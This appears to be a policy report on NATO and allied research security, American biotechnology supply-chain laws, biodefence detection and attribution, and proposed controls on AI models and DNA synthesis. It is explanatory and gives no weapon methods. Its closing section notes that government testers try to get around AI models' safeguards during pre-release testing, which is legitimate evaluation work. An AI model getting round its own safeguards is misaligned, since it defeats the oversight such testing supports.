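Allies that share samples, genetic sequences and test results have to keep rivals from getting them. They also need to protect the scientists who do the work and the companies that supply the laboratories. NATO approved its first policy on research security on 4 December 2026, but most of the legally binding rules are national, and the most far-reaching are American.

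### What a rival could gain

Research is most worth stealing before it is published. NATO (2022) has used the term "knowledge security" for reducing the risks of espionage, intellectual property theft, data leaks and unwanted transfers of knowledge. If a military laboratory learned that a new detector misses certain bacteria, a rival could obtain the results by hacking the laboratory, paying for a joint project or hiring the scientist who ran the tests. Hiring the scientist may be legal, and would also give the rival practical skills that aren't recorded in the laboratory's files.

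NATO's 2024 strategy mentions that genetic and health data could be used for weapons, surveillance and the enhancement of rival forces. Surveillance is the most realistic danger today, because it needs only methods that police and genealogists already use. A rival with a large DNA database could identify an undercover officer even if only the officer's cousin had taken a DNA test. In 2019 the Pentagon advised troops not to use home DNA kits, partly because of such security fears. A soldier's leaked genome stays useful for life because, unlike a password, it cannot be changed.

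A rival can also gain power through suppliers, by threatening to stop deliveries. In his 2025 conference speech, as published by NATO, Mark Rutte said that China had worked to dominate biotechnology by concentrating production at home and restricting exports. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Names WuXi AppTec on Chinese Military List* (2026) reports that, as of 2024, the Chinese contractor WuXi AppTec was producing much of the active ingredient in Zepbound, an American obesity drug. An army could manage without Zepbound, but similar dependence on one country for an antibiotic would be much more serious. Some suppliers also handle their customers' data, for example when they sequence DNA samples.

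### Why AI makes biological data more valuable

A rival once needed many specialists to use a large biological dataset. Now an AI model can find patterns across millions of records and apply them to people or proteins outside the data. The owner can also train many models on one dataset, or combine it with others. For instance, DNA records linked to health records and fitness readings might help an air force predict which recruits will cope well with lack of sleep.

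Good experimental data are also scarce. A thief who copies them avoids years of laboratory work, and the victim may never notice because the original files are still there.

Governments cannot recall data that scientists have already published. The main public databases of DNA sequences in America, Europe and Japan copy each other's records every day, and researchers download their own copies. Deleting a record from one website leaves the other copies in place. Deleting a model's training data does not remove what the model has already learned from it. The developer could train a new model without that data, but anyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

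Protection therefore has to come before publication, when it is hardest to know whether data will be dangerous or useful. Information hazards, which NATO's Cartagena workshop discussed, pose this dilemma. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine makers began designing vaccines within days. A long security review would have delayed that work, and more people would have died.

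### NATO's first Research Security Policy

NATO had been moving towards the new policy since 2025, when its science and technology strategy made "Safeguard and Protect" one of three goals. NATO said this goal would help defend people and ideas while promoting research security. In its announcement, NATO (2026) says the policy is meant to better protect the "Science and Technology Enterprise" and its technological advantage.

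"Enterprise" is NATO's broad name for its research and innovation activities, which should include the Science and Technology Organization's joint teams. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO enacts first research security policy to counter foreign interference risks* (2026), the policy is meant to prevent unauthorised access, foreign interference, misappropriation and unwanted knowledge transfers. It also aims to keep international scientific cooperation open and recognises the freedom of research.

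NATO has published a summary of the policy. The newspaper's account describes aims but no checks, deadlines or penalties, so it is unclear what scientists will have to do differently. A useful policy would at least specify who vets members of a research team, who may open the team's files and whom to tell about a suspicious contact.

NATO's policy "respects the prerogatives" of national research security policies. A Dutch scientist in a NATO team will presumably follow NATO's policy in the team's work and Dutch rules at home. If another team member's country has looser rules than the Netherlands, a rival will look for the results there.

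NATO's Science and Technology Board developed the policy with help from a committee of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. The assembly will now work with legislators to advance research security in their own countries. It cannot pass laws, but its members can propose them in their parliaments, giving the policy a route into national law that the 2024 biotechnology strategy lacked.

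The new policy achieves only part of the biotechnology strategy's aim. Under the strategy, Allies should limit rivals' access to biological data wherever the data are held, and most are held by hospitals, universities and companies that do no research for NATO. Only national governments can regulate those institutions. The table shows the main measures and their legal force.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
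|---|---|---|
| NATO Research Security Policy | Approved | NATO's own research and innovation activities |
| NATO's 2024 aim on biological data | Political commitment | Nobody legally |
| EU recommendation on research security | Advice | Nobody legally |
| Canada's law on human pathogens and toxins | In force | Laboratories that work with them, including universities and hospitals |
| Britain's National Security and Investment Act | In force | Buyers of sensitive companies and assets |
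| US limits on transfers of bulk genetic data | In force | American people and organisations |
| US limits on investment in Chinese biotechnology | Proposed | American investors, if adopted |
| US BIOSECURE Act | Law, with bans expected from 2028 | Federal agencies, their contractors and grant recipients |

### Checks on researchers and partners

Research security rules usually make an institution responsible for checking its own staff and partners. The *Research Security Plan Guidance Template* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines research security as managing risk to protect research, including results and know-how, "until they are ready to be shared". This definition treats secrecy as temporary, which suits most biology but works less well for dangerous findings that may never be ready to share.

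In July 2024 the White House issued guidelines for institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal support for science and engineering. These institutions must certify that they run a research security programme that includes training, according to ODNI's *Research Security*. The threshold spares small colleges the expense, but they can employ people with valuable knowledge too.

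EU governments adopted a recommendation on research security in 2024, but member states can still choose how far to follow it. The Council of the European Union reports that about 500 policymakers and specialists met in Brussels in October 2025 to review progress.

Canada's rules are stricter where research involves dangerous material. *Balancing Research Security* (Council of Canadian Academies, 2025) explains that the country's law on human pathogens and toxins relies on licences and security clearances, and singles out agents with dual-use potential. Like Denmark's licensing system, the law would not apply to someone who copied a dataset.

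### Screening investment in both directions

Buying a company can be easier than stealing its research. For the session on protecting innovations at the 2025 biotechnology conference, NATO asked participants what good practice already existed and how to counter hostile investment and unwanted access to data, including through data protection and cybersecurity.

Most Allies now screen foreign investment. In Britain, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and potentially block a deal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence research security* notes that the act also covers universities' designs, software, source code and intellectual property. A foreign company could therefore face a review even if it only wanted to buy a university's protein-design program.

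A company with valuable data may also come up for sale unexpectedly. The American DNA-testing company 23andMe, which had about 15 million customers, went bankrupt in March 2025, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought it. A law passed that December requires American intelligence agencies to help the officials who review purchases by foreign entities of concern. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced intelligence community support to secure United States biological data* (2025) specifically covers Chinese attempts to obtain biological data, including by supporting other countries' health systems. If the United States shares that intelligence, it might help an Ally that is considering an offer of cheap Chinese sequencing machines.

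The United States also restricts outbound investment through the COINS Act of 2025, which covers sensitive technologies in China and other countries of concern. The act did not originally cover biotechnology, but on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding it. *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the proposal would require screening for some deals with Chinese life science companies and prohibit others. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final regulations.

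The proposal covers many types of drug but exempts licensing deals (Liu, 2026, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*). In these deals, an American company typically pays for the rights to a Chinese medicine. The exemption makes some sense because the knowledge mostly moves to the American buyer, though the payment still helps the Chinese company grow. A separate bill in Congress would extend the restrictions to licensing and joint ventures.

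Supporters of the proposal mostly talk about industry. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the proposal as a step towards making Americans' medicines in America. That is a reasonable aim for a country worried about shortages, but it is different from preventing biological weapons.

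Blocking investment from rival countries can leave a start-up without funding. In its 2024 strategy, NATO therefore promised that DIANA, the NATO Innovation Fund and Allies would offer "trusted alternatives". The fund's €1 billion has to cover every technology it invests in, so national governments and private investors would have to provide most of the replacement funding.

### Export licences and access to databases

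Most NATO members belong to the Australia Group, whose common export control lists include certain pathogens and large fermenters, along with some related software and know-how. Each government decides whether to grant a licence, so an exporter may be refused one while a competitor in another country receives it.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added some advanced machines for measuring cells and proteins to its own export controls, partly because their output could train biological AI models. Customs officers can stop a machine at a port, but software is harder to control. American export rules generally do not apply to programs that their developers have already published, including many biological design tools.

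Database rules control who may see the data. UK Biobank holds genetic and health information on half a million volunteers. Approved researchers do most of their analysis on its online platform, so they do not each need to keep a full copy of the records. UK Biobank can also see who used which data, although an approved researcher could still misuse the results.

US Justice Department rules that took effect in April 2025 prohibit Americans from giving China, Russia and four other countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, with exceptions for purposes such as federally funded research. The rules also cover data with the names removed. That month, the National Institutes of Health closed its restricted databases to researchers in the same six countries.

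These rules cover human data and protect much more against surveillance than against weapons. A weapon designer would probably learn more from data on how changes to a microbe affect its behaviour, and much of that data is in open databases. Some scientists want to keep the most dangerous microbial data out of AI training, but governments have mostly left that choice to developers.

### What the BIOSECURE Act does

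The BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the fiscal 2026 defence act, is the strongest American measure against Chinese biotechnology suppliers. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) explains that it will stop federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". Agencies also will not be able to contract with businesses that would use such equipment or services to carry out the work, or allow grants and loans to be spent on them.

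The act does not ban the suppliers from the American market. A drug company could still use a listed Chinese laboratory for a medicine it sells privately, but not for a vaccine it develops under a Pentagon contract. The same applies to European companies that want American federal contracts. A French hospital with no such contract could keep buying from any supplier, and NATO has no power to stop it.

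An earlier version of the bill named five companies. Van der Kley notes in *The final BIOSECURE Act* that two were contract manufacturers and three worked in genomics. He sees two motives behind the choice, one of them economic security. The inclusion of three genomics companies suggests that the other was concern about genetic data.

The final act names no companies and leaves the White House budget office to draw up the list. The list can include biotechnology companies that the Pentagon already lists as Chinese military companies. The office can also add a company if it finds that the company works in biotechnology, is controlled by or acts for a hostile government, and poses a security risk, for example by passing on genetic data. Companies considered on this second ground must receive notice and a chance to object.

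Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026) sets out the latest dates the law allows.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | The budget office publishes its first list |
| June 2027 | It issues guidance to agencies |
| June 2028 | Officials revise the federal purchasing rules |
| August to September 2028 | The bans begin |
| About June 2033 | Protection for most older contracts ends |

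BGI and MGI, Chinese makers of DNA sequencing technology, were on the Pentagon's list when the act became law, so contracts with them will not get the five-year protection. Agencies can make exceptions for declared health emergencies and overseas medical care. An agency head can also waive the bans for up to a year, and then once more for 180 days, if the budget office agrees.

Since 30 June 2026, a separate law has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on its own list. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon must also avoid goods and services that contain a listed company's products anywhere in the supply chain. Defence contractors will therefore need to know who supplies their suppliers a year before the main BIOSECURE bans begin.

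Ohio State University's *Updated federal government restrictions* warns staff that they will not be able to buy from companies of concern with federal funds or use those companies' products in federally funded work. A biologist might have to replace a working sequencer or use it only for projects with other funding.

American officials can also use import bans against the same companies. On 29 October 2026, customs officers began blocking imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech over alleged links to forced labour in Xinjiang. Tang (2026), in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, reports that BGI denied using forced labour and that China called the ban "political manipulation". A week earlier, according to Bergeson (2026) in *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*, a Republican representative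 had introduced three bills on Chinese dual-use technology in American defence systems, but they have not become law.

### The WuXi AppTec case

The Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on its list in June 2026, saying in one sentence that the company was indirectly owned by one Chinese state body and indirectly affiliated with another and with the Chinese military. WuXi sued three days later. About 70% of its 2025 revenue came from American customers, and some of them had already begun to leave.

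The evidence was poor. The Pentagon's internal report said that a fund linked to a state aircraft maker held 5.32% of WuXi. According to Greenberg Traurig, the fund had invested 5.32% of its money in WuXi, but its stake in the company was about 0.001%. The report also cited studies with universities linked to China's defence industry, but the records named WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The case also relied on a single study that a subsidiary had carried out with a military hospital.

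On 7 August a federal judge ordered the Pentagon not to enforce the listing while the case continued. He found in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon had probably acted arbitrarily and that WuXi was suffering harm that winning the case later could not undo. Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026) reported that the Pentagon removed the company from the list in November.

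WuXi could still face US restrictions, however. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, presents the removal as a defeat for American overreach, but also quotes the official notice that the decision was "without prejudice" to a new listing. The budget office could also name WuXi by the second BIOSECURE route, which does not depend on the Pentagon's list.

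The case shows that a government can seriously damage a company with a listing it cannot justify, but not that Chinese suppliers are safe. Customers left within weeks, long before any BIOSECURE ban could take effect. A government that gave companies the main evidence before listing them would catch errors like the 5.32% figure, though it would sometimes have to withhold secret intelligence.

### Costs and replies

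Moving production of a biological medicine to a new supplier usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to Greenberg Traurig, and a new factory may need approval from the medicines regulator. If many companies leave Chinese suppliers after the December list, they will compete for the same spare capacity. However, analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* expected Chinese companies to keep customers because they are cheaper.

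Defenders can point to the long timetable and the waivers, and argue that a planned change of supplier is much less disruptive than a sudden one in a crisis. This argument is a good one in the case of medicines that armed forces need, provided the government pays for extra capacity before it removes the old supplier. China could still retaliate sooner. Since July 2026 it has applied export controls and security reviews to its companies' foreign investments, which gives Beijing more say over the know-how they take abroad.

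Security checks also slow research and can deter good scientists from taking part. In 2018, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also pursued academics over undisclosed links to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the campaign in 2022 after critics said it had made people of Chinese origin feel like suspects.

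A country that drives such scientists away may give its rival the skills it wanted to protect. The best response is to assess everyone by the same test: what they would have access to and whether they have undisclosed obligations. NIST's template is meant to combine safeguards with an "inclusive culture" that supports international work. Universities could make this approach more credible by publishing how many applicants they refuse, on what grounds, and how many win an appeal.

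Secrecy also causes diplomatic problems. Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection regime, other governments may read new restrictions as a sign of weapons work. Rutte criticised China's restrictions on human genetics as a weapon of trade, but NATO also asks Allies, in its own strategy, to limit rivals' access to biological data. NATO and China can therefore both defend their own rules as protective while calling the other's aggressive.

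Allies can reduce the suspicion by disclosing a project's purpose, funding and oversight while protecting its technical details. Canada already publishes independent reviews of its defensive research at Suffield. A government that closes a database could explain what it closed and why, and let an independent committee check that the reason still holds.

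## Detecting and defending against engineered biological agents

Research security cannot keep every dangerous skill or dataset from a determined rival, so Allies also need to be able to withstand an attack. They have to detect the outbreak, identify the agent and who released it, and protect and treat people in the meantime. Several of these steps are harder if the agent is engineered, meaning deliberately altered or designed.

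### What members have committed to

NATO members agreed the current Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Defence Policy in June 2022, replacing one from 2009. In broad terms, it commits them to giving their armed forces the people, equipment, plans and training to keep fighting after a CBRN attack, and to making their societies resilient enough to recover from one. NATO calls providing these capabilities a "fundamentally national responsibility". It acknowledges that some shortfalls remain but does not name the countries that have them.

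In its CBRN Defence Concept, NATO (2025) turned the policy into guidance for armed forces. Every soldier should be able to recognise and report an attack, survive it and carry on with the mission. Selected people in each unit need extra training so they can keep the unit working, and specialist units do the most difficult jobs. The table shows who does what in a biological attack.

| Step | Who does most of the work | What NATO adds |
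|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Civilian health agencies and military doctors | Shared information and intelligence |
| Detection | Hospitals and specialist military units | A common warning and reporting network |
| Identification | National laboratories | Scientists on call through its Reachback Element |
| Attribution | The government of the attacked country | A forum for comparing evidence |
| Protection | Each country's armed forces | Standards, exercises and a multinational task force |
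| Treatment | Hospitals and military medical services | Guidelines and coordination of aid |

The Reachback Element is part of the Joint CBRN Defence Centre of Excellence in the Czech Republic, which also trains specialists. The task force consists of a defence battalion and a team that assesses incidents, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website. NATO activated the task force in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. One battalion could help protect a deployed force but could do little for a large city.

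### Noticing an outbreak

A biological attack might first appear as a cluster of unexplained illnesses or unusual losses on farms, and NATO's concept accepts that the medical system may be the first to recognise it.

Participants in the March 2026 Livermore workshop thought that two proven methods, testing sewage and testing random samples of people, were too often dismissed. A single sewage sample can cover thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor, but it does not show who is ill. Random testing shows how far a disease has spread. Buchanan and colleagues report that the tools for discovering an outbreak and finding its origin differ from those for deciding how to protect people, and that governments have struggled to balance the two.

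The participants also warned that people are unlikely to trust a system in an emergency if nobody uses it in normal times. Britain's rapid test for severe lung infections is a good model because doctors use it to choose treatments for ordinary patients, and it could also reveal an unfamiliar microbe.

Most participants wanted health and defence agencies to cooperate but not merge. NATO holds senior-level meetings between the two sides, and the one on 19 November 2026 was the fourth, according to NATO (2026). But disease surveillance depends more on the daily work of local laboratories than on these meetings.

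### Detectors built around lists

Most biological detectors look for particular agents. Some use antibodies that stick to a known feature of a microbe, and others search for short stretches of known DNA. These tests can be quick and accurate, but they can only find the agents their designers chose. A newly discovered natural microbe will not be among them, and an engineered one may lack the feature that the test detects. Giordano warns that modified agents could escape traditional surveillance. Testing for more agents helps only partly, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

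The best-known system in use is BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the United States has run since 2003 in more than 30 cities. Staff collect the filters by hand and laboratories test them for a short list of agents, so a warning can take up to 36 hours. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the laboratories had confirmed 149 detections by the end of 2014, none linked to an attack. The tests had mostly worked as designed but had found natural microbes closely related to the agents on the list. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled a faster, automated version in 2014.

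The main alternative is to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and use software to look for anything unusual. This method doesn't require a list of agents to look for, but air and sewage are full of uncatalogued harmless microbes, so an unfamiliar sequence is not necessarily dangerous. AI could help by predicting what an unknown gene does, though its predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar viruses. Toxins need separate chemical tests.

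AI can also look for signs of illness in people, even when the microbe responsible is unknown. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US military gave smartwatches and sensor rings to 9,381 personnel and used an AI model to estimate each wearer's risk of infection. Conroy and colleagues reported in 2022 that risk scores rose an average of 2.3 days before an infected person took a COVID-19 test. Given one infected and one uninfected person, the model would rank the infected one higher about 82% of the time. The model is useful for deciding whom to test first, but it isn't accurate enough to show that anyone is infected, let alone that an attack has taken place.

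NATO's 2024 strategy lists AI-enabled biosensors among the opportunities that biotechnology offers, but national governments decide whether to buy them. The Brussels Times' *Six EU nations join forces on military tech to cut CBRN risks* (2026) reports that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia agreed in November to explore buying surveillance equipment and services together. All but Austria are NATO members. Their declaration doesn't commit them to buy anything, and the project seems to focus less on biological threats than on chemical and radiological ones, which are generally easier to detect from a distance.

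### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are very rare. The chance that an alarm is real depends on three numbers:

- *p*, the share of samples that contain an agent from an attack;
- *s*, the chance that the detector raises an alarm when the agent is present;
- *f*, the chance that it raises an alarm when the agent is absent.

The formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

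**Chance that an alarm is real = (s × p) ÷ [(s × p) + f × (1 − p)]**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country has 1,000 sensors that each test one air sample a day, which makes 3.65 million samples in ten years. One attack occurs in that time, and it reaches one sensor on one day. The detector catches 99% of real agents (*s* = 0.99) and gives a false alarm for one clean sample in 10,000 (*f* = 0.0001).

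Over the ten years, the country should expect about 365 false alarms and at most one real one. The chance that any particular alarm is real is about one in 370. After a few dozen false alarms, officials would probably stop rushing to respond, and might be slow if a real one came.

One solution is to require two sensors to agree. Suppose the country places its sensors in 500 neighbouring pairs, and the attack reaches both sensors in a pair. If errors occur independently, both sensors in some pair will give a false alarm on the same day only about once in 550 years, so a double alarm is about 98% likely to be real. In practice, errors are often not independent. A dust storm could carry the same harmless soil bacterium to both sensors, so a good second test should work differently from the first.

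Intelligence can change the result just as much. If a commander has good reason to think that one sample in 1,000 will contain an agent, an alarm from the same single detector is about 91% likely to be real. A sensor that would be a nuisance in a peaceful city could therefore be valuable at an air base under threat. In either place, the first response to an alarm should take little effort, such as running a second test and calling local hospitals. Commanders can also tell troops to put on masks, which is easy to reverse.

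### Identifying the agent and whoever released it

After an alarm, a national laboratory has to identify the agent and find out which drugs work against it. A mobile laboratory, like the Belgian one at NATO's 2025 conference, can save time by starting this work on site. An engineered agent may take longer to identify, because a test might detect most of a microbe but miss the part that someone changed.

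Livermore participants thought AI was especially promising for finding inserted genes and other signs of manipulation. It may also help identify the designer, since laboratories have habits in how they assemble DNA. In a public competition in 2020, the best models picked the right laboratory about four times out of five, from more than 1,000 candidates. But the models were trained on designs those laboratories had openly shared. A secret weapons laboratory would not share its designs, so the success rate in a real investigation could be much lower.

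The American anthrax letters of 2001 show how hard attribution can be, even when the agent has not been engineered. The FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that the letters were sent by a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, who had died before he could stand trial. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. Investigators also need ordinary evidence, such as travel records, purchases and witnesses.

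The attacked country leads the work of identifying who was responsible. NATO's policy calls attribution a "national prerogative", and its 2025 concept gives the alliance only a "subordinate, supporting role". Allies can share intelligence, lend laboratories and support a UN investigation. This lets a government accuse an attacker without waiting for 32 countries to agree. A joint NATO military response would still need consensus, so the evidence has to persuade allies that may not have seen the original samples.

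AI could also make the evidence less trustworthy. DiEuliis and colleagues warn that an adversary could use it to create false health data that hide the source of an outbreak, or to raise the alarm about one that does not exist. A government could also use fabricated evidence to accuse a rival of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. DiEuliis and colleagues recommend combining health data with other intelligence and using AI systems whose results people can interpret. Investigators can also check the data against physical samples. If a database shows hundreds of patients with a strange infection, they can ask several hospitals for samples and have separate laboratories test them.

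### Protecting troops

Physical protection is especially useful against an engineered agent because it often works before the agent has been identified. A good mask filter traps airborne particles whether or not the microbe is known, and closed shelters with filtered air work the same way. Neither helps soldiers who breathed in the agent before anyone noticed it, which is likely in a covert attack.

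Protective suits are hot and tiring, so an army that reacts to every false alarm will wear out its troops. The suits also have to fit, and in its concept NATO asks members to adapt protective gear to women's bodies as well as men's.

Members train for these conditions nationally and through NATO. The JCBRN Defence COE's magazine, *CBRN Defence Response* (2023), covers the Czech-based centre's support for annual exercises and for Clean Care 2022, which brought together CBRN specialists and medical staff. The two groups need to practise together because they must decontaminate a casualty quickly enough to save the patient but thoroughly enough to avoid contaminating the hospital. NATO also recommends realistic training with live agents. It publishes much less about how well units perform in exercises, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are ready.

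The US Army has a new strategy to prepare soldiers to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*). In October 2026 officials gave reporters more detail on the strategy, including the Army's turn to AI (Vincent, 2026, *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*). The 2035 deadline is distant given how quickly AI is improving, and the Army would be wise to set some earlier ones for testing its detectors.

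### Treating the sick

A military medical service can vaccinate troops before an attack only if somebody has predicted the agent. After exposure, it can start treatment only once it has a detection, an intelligence report or a sick patient. Each country decides which drugs to give its own troops, but NATO asks governments to tell their allies what they use. For example, a Dutch medic treating a Polish soldier needs to know which drugs the soldier has already taken, because another drug could react badly with them.

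AI could speed up the design of vaccines, antibodies and drugs, but this may save less time than expected because design is already one of the faster steps. The first COVID-19 vaccines took days to design but about 11 months to test and approve. AI would save more time if it could reject poor candidates before trials or improve manufacturing. Governments can also prepare by agreeing trial plans and reserving factory space before they know which disease they will face.

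In September 2026 the U.S. Department of War published an agreement on this work with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health. The two will research treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment, according to *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026). The partnership makes sense because a drug that works against a natural infection may also work against a deliberate one, and doctors will already have experience using it.

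A country short of supplies can ask for help through NATO's Euro-Atlantic Disaster Response Coordination Centre, which matches requests with offers around the clock. During the pandemic, Allies mostly helped one another with transport, including airlift, and provided less medical or specialist CBRN assistance. In a large attack, several countries might need the same drugs at once, and the centre could not help if no country had any to spare. NATO's guidelines recommend shared stockpiles of equipment and medicines but are not binding. In November 2026, the chair of NATO's military medical committee called for medical readiness to become a "core warfighting requirement", The Brussels Times reported. That would give medical services a stronger claim on defence budgets.

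### Denial, punishment and covert attacks

Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that an attack would achieve little, for instance because doctors would spot the disease early and troops would keep fighting. Deterrence by punishment means convincing the attacker that the harm from the response would outweigh any gain from the attack. NATO's 2022 policy relies on both. It says that good defences reduce the advantage an adversary could hope for and that NATO forces will be ready to act against the source of an attack, but it does not specify what action they would take.

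A government that expects its victim to mistake a biological attack for a natural outbreak has little reason to fear retaliation, which is why Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution as a form of deterrence. Attribution can deter without being certain, but the attacker must think that discovery is likely and that the victim's allies would believe the evidence.

Participants in the Livermore workshop found renewed interest in the Pentagon in tailoring deterrence to biological weapons. They expected an attacker to act covertly, so they treated quick detection and attribution as central. They wanted different strategies for different attackers, and thought AI could help with detection, attribution and the rapid development of treatments. Six days before the workshop opened, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defence,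 gave the main speech at the launch of the report *Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) presents the launch as part of a national effort.

According to the organisers' summary, the technology for strong deterrence and defence is now largely available, but nobody has combined it into a working system. This assessment of the technology may be too optimistic, because the failure rate of AI attribution in a real case is unknown and false alarms will remain a problem even if sensors improve. The organisers also concede that deterrence of biological attacks "seems to operate weakly".

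Past poisonings suggest that punishment has limits as a deterrent. After Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury nerve agent attack in 2018, more than 20 countries expelled Russian officials. If the five European governments that investigated Alexei Navalny's death are right, Russia later killed him with a toxin. Expulsions may be too mild to deter a government that is determined to kill someone. A mass attack on an Ally would probably bring a much harsher response, but only if the victim could show who was responsible.

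Denial is the safer investment because it does not depend on finding the culprit. It works less well against an attacker who wants only to kill a few people or cause fear, since even a well-run response might not prevent either.

Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios distort policy on unconventional weapons. In an article on biodefence, Mauroni also complains that officials and think tanks exaggerate the danger and propose impressive new ideas while ignoring how the government already handles biological threats. These criticisms are a fair warning against buying a special system for every imaginable weapon, but they apply much less to masks, disease surveillance and trained medics, which would be useful in many emergencies.

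### When defensive research looks offensive

Defensive research can look like weapons work, and AI adds new examples. To find out whether a detector would miss an AI-designed protein, a team has to design some proteins and test them against it, so outsiders may suspect the team of looking for ways to evade detection.

In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, without live agent, to understand the threat. American officials considered the work defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control specialists disagreed, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes and makes no explicit exception for copies built for study. The United States had not mentioned the project in its annual reports to other treaty members.

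Governments can reduce suspicion of their defensive research by letting outsiders examine it. In 2016 Germany invited foreign experts to visit the armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich and judge whether its work was consistent with the treaty. Canada's independent review committee serves a similar purpose. Visitors see only what the host shows them, but repeated visits make it harder to hide a change in the scale or purpose of the work.

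At Livermore, some participants wanted the United States to use trust-building measures to answer false claims about American weapons. Others pointed out that officials would first have to work out what they could reveal without exposing secret capabilities.

NATO's 2024 strategy says that the alliance's work on biotechnology must not contradict or undermine the Biological Weapons Convention, but it does not specify who should check compliance. NATO could ask members to have an independent reviewer examine sensitive defensive projects, including purely computational ones, before they begin. The reviewer should be able to recommend a safer way of answering the same question, such as testing a detector with harmless proteins.

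## Proposed controls on AI models, DNA synthesis and treaty compliance

Detectors, masks and medicines limit the damage from an attack. Governments can also try to prevent one by controlling the data AI models learn from, the models themselves and the DNA people order, and by checking what other states do in their laboratories. As of December 2026, most of these controls are voluntary or only proposed. Controls on DNA synthesis have advanced furthest, because in November the United States adopted conditions that federally funded scientists will have to meet.

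| Point of control | Who runs it, or would run it | Status in December 2026 | What defence bodies can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | AI developers and database owners | Voluntary | Advice on which data are dangerous |
| Model testing | AI companies, with British and American government testers | Mostly voluntary; EU law covers the most powerful models | Classified threat knowledge, secure laboratories |
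| Access to design tools | The tools' developers | Voluntary | Conditions on tools they fund |
| DNA synthesis | Suppliers, with government standards | US funding condition, British guidance, EU proposal | Purchasing conditions, help with testing |
| Checks on states | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Under negotiation | Intelligence, openness about their own work |

The Federation of American Scientists reports that specialists at its 2025 meeting thought safeguards inside AI models were necessary but not enough, because a hostile user can switch between models. They saw more immediate promise in controls outside the models, such as checks on DNA orders. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis the two critical choke points. The Bipartisan Commission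 on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also names both.

### Training data

A model usually performs worse on subjects missing from its training data. A developer can therefore remove the most dangerous biological data before training, then test whether the finished model lacks the related abilities. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA from across the living world, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

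EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the method on small language models in 2025 by filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data. The models kept their general abilities, and the researchers found it hard to teach them the missing material afterwards. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so the method would do little to stop someone who already had the right papers. It may also work less well in much larger models, which can infer more from related facts.

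In early 2026 a group of scientists proposed in the journal Science that governments sort biological data into levels, as they do with laboratories. Most data would stay open, and researchers would need approval to use the small share that could most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also see governing biological data as part of prevention. No NATO member appears to have written such levels into law.

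Biodefence scientists could help set the levels, since they know which measurements would be useful to a weapons programme. A detailed public list of these measurements would be an information hazard, so they would have to give some of this advice in confidence. Defence ministries can act alone on data they pay for. The Pentagon, for example, could decide who may train a model on each of its biological datasets before releasing any of them.

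### Testing models before release

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test advanced models for their governments. Companies give them access under voluntary agreements, often before release. The testers ask the models biological questions, study how much a model helps people with practical tasks, and try to get around its safeguards. They report their findings to the company, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. Neither body is known to have the power to block a model.

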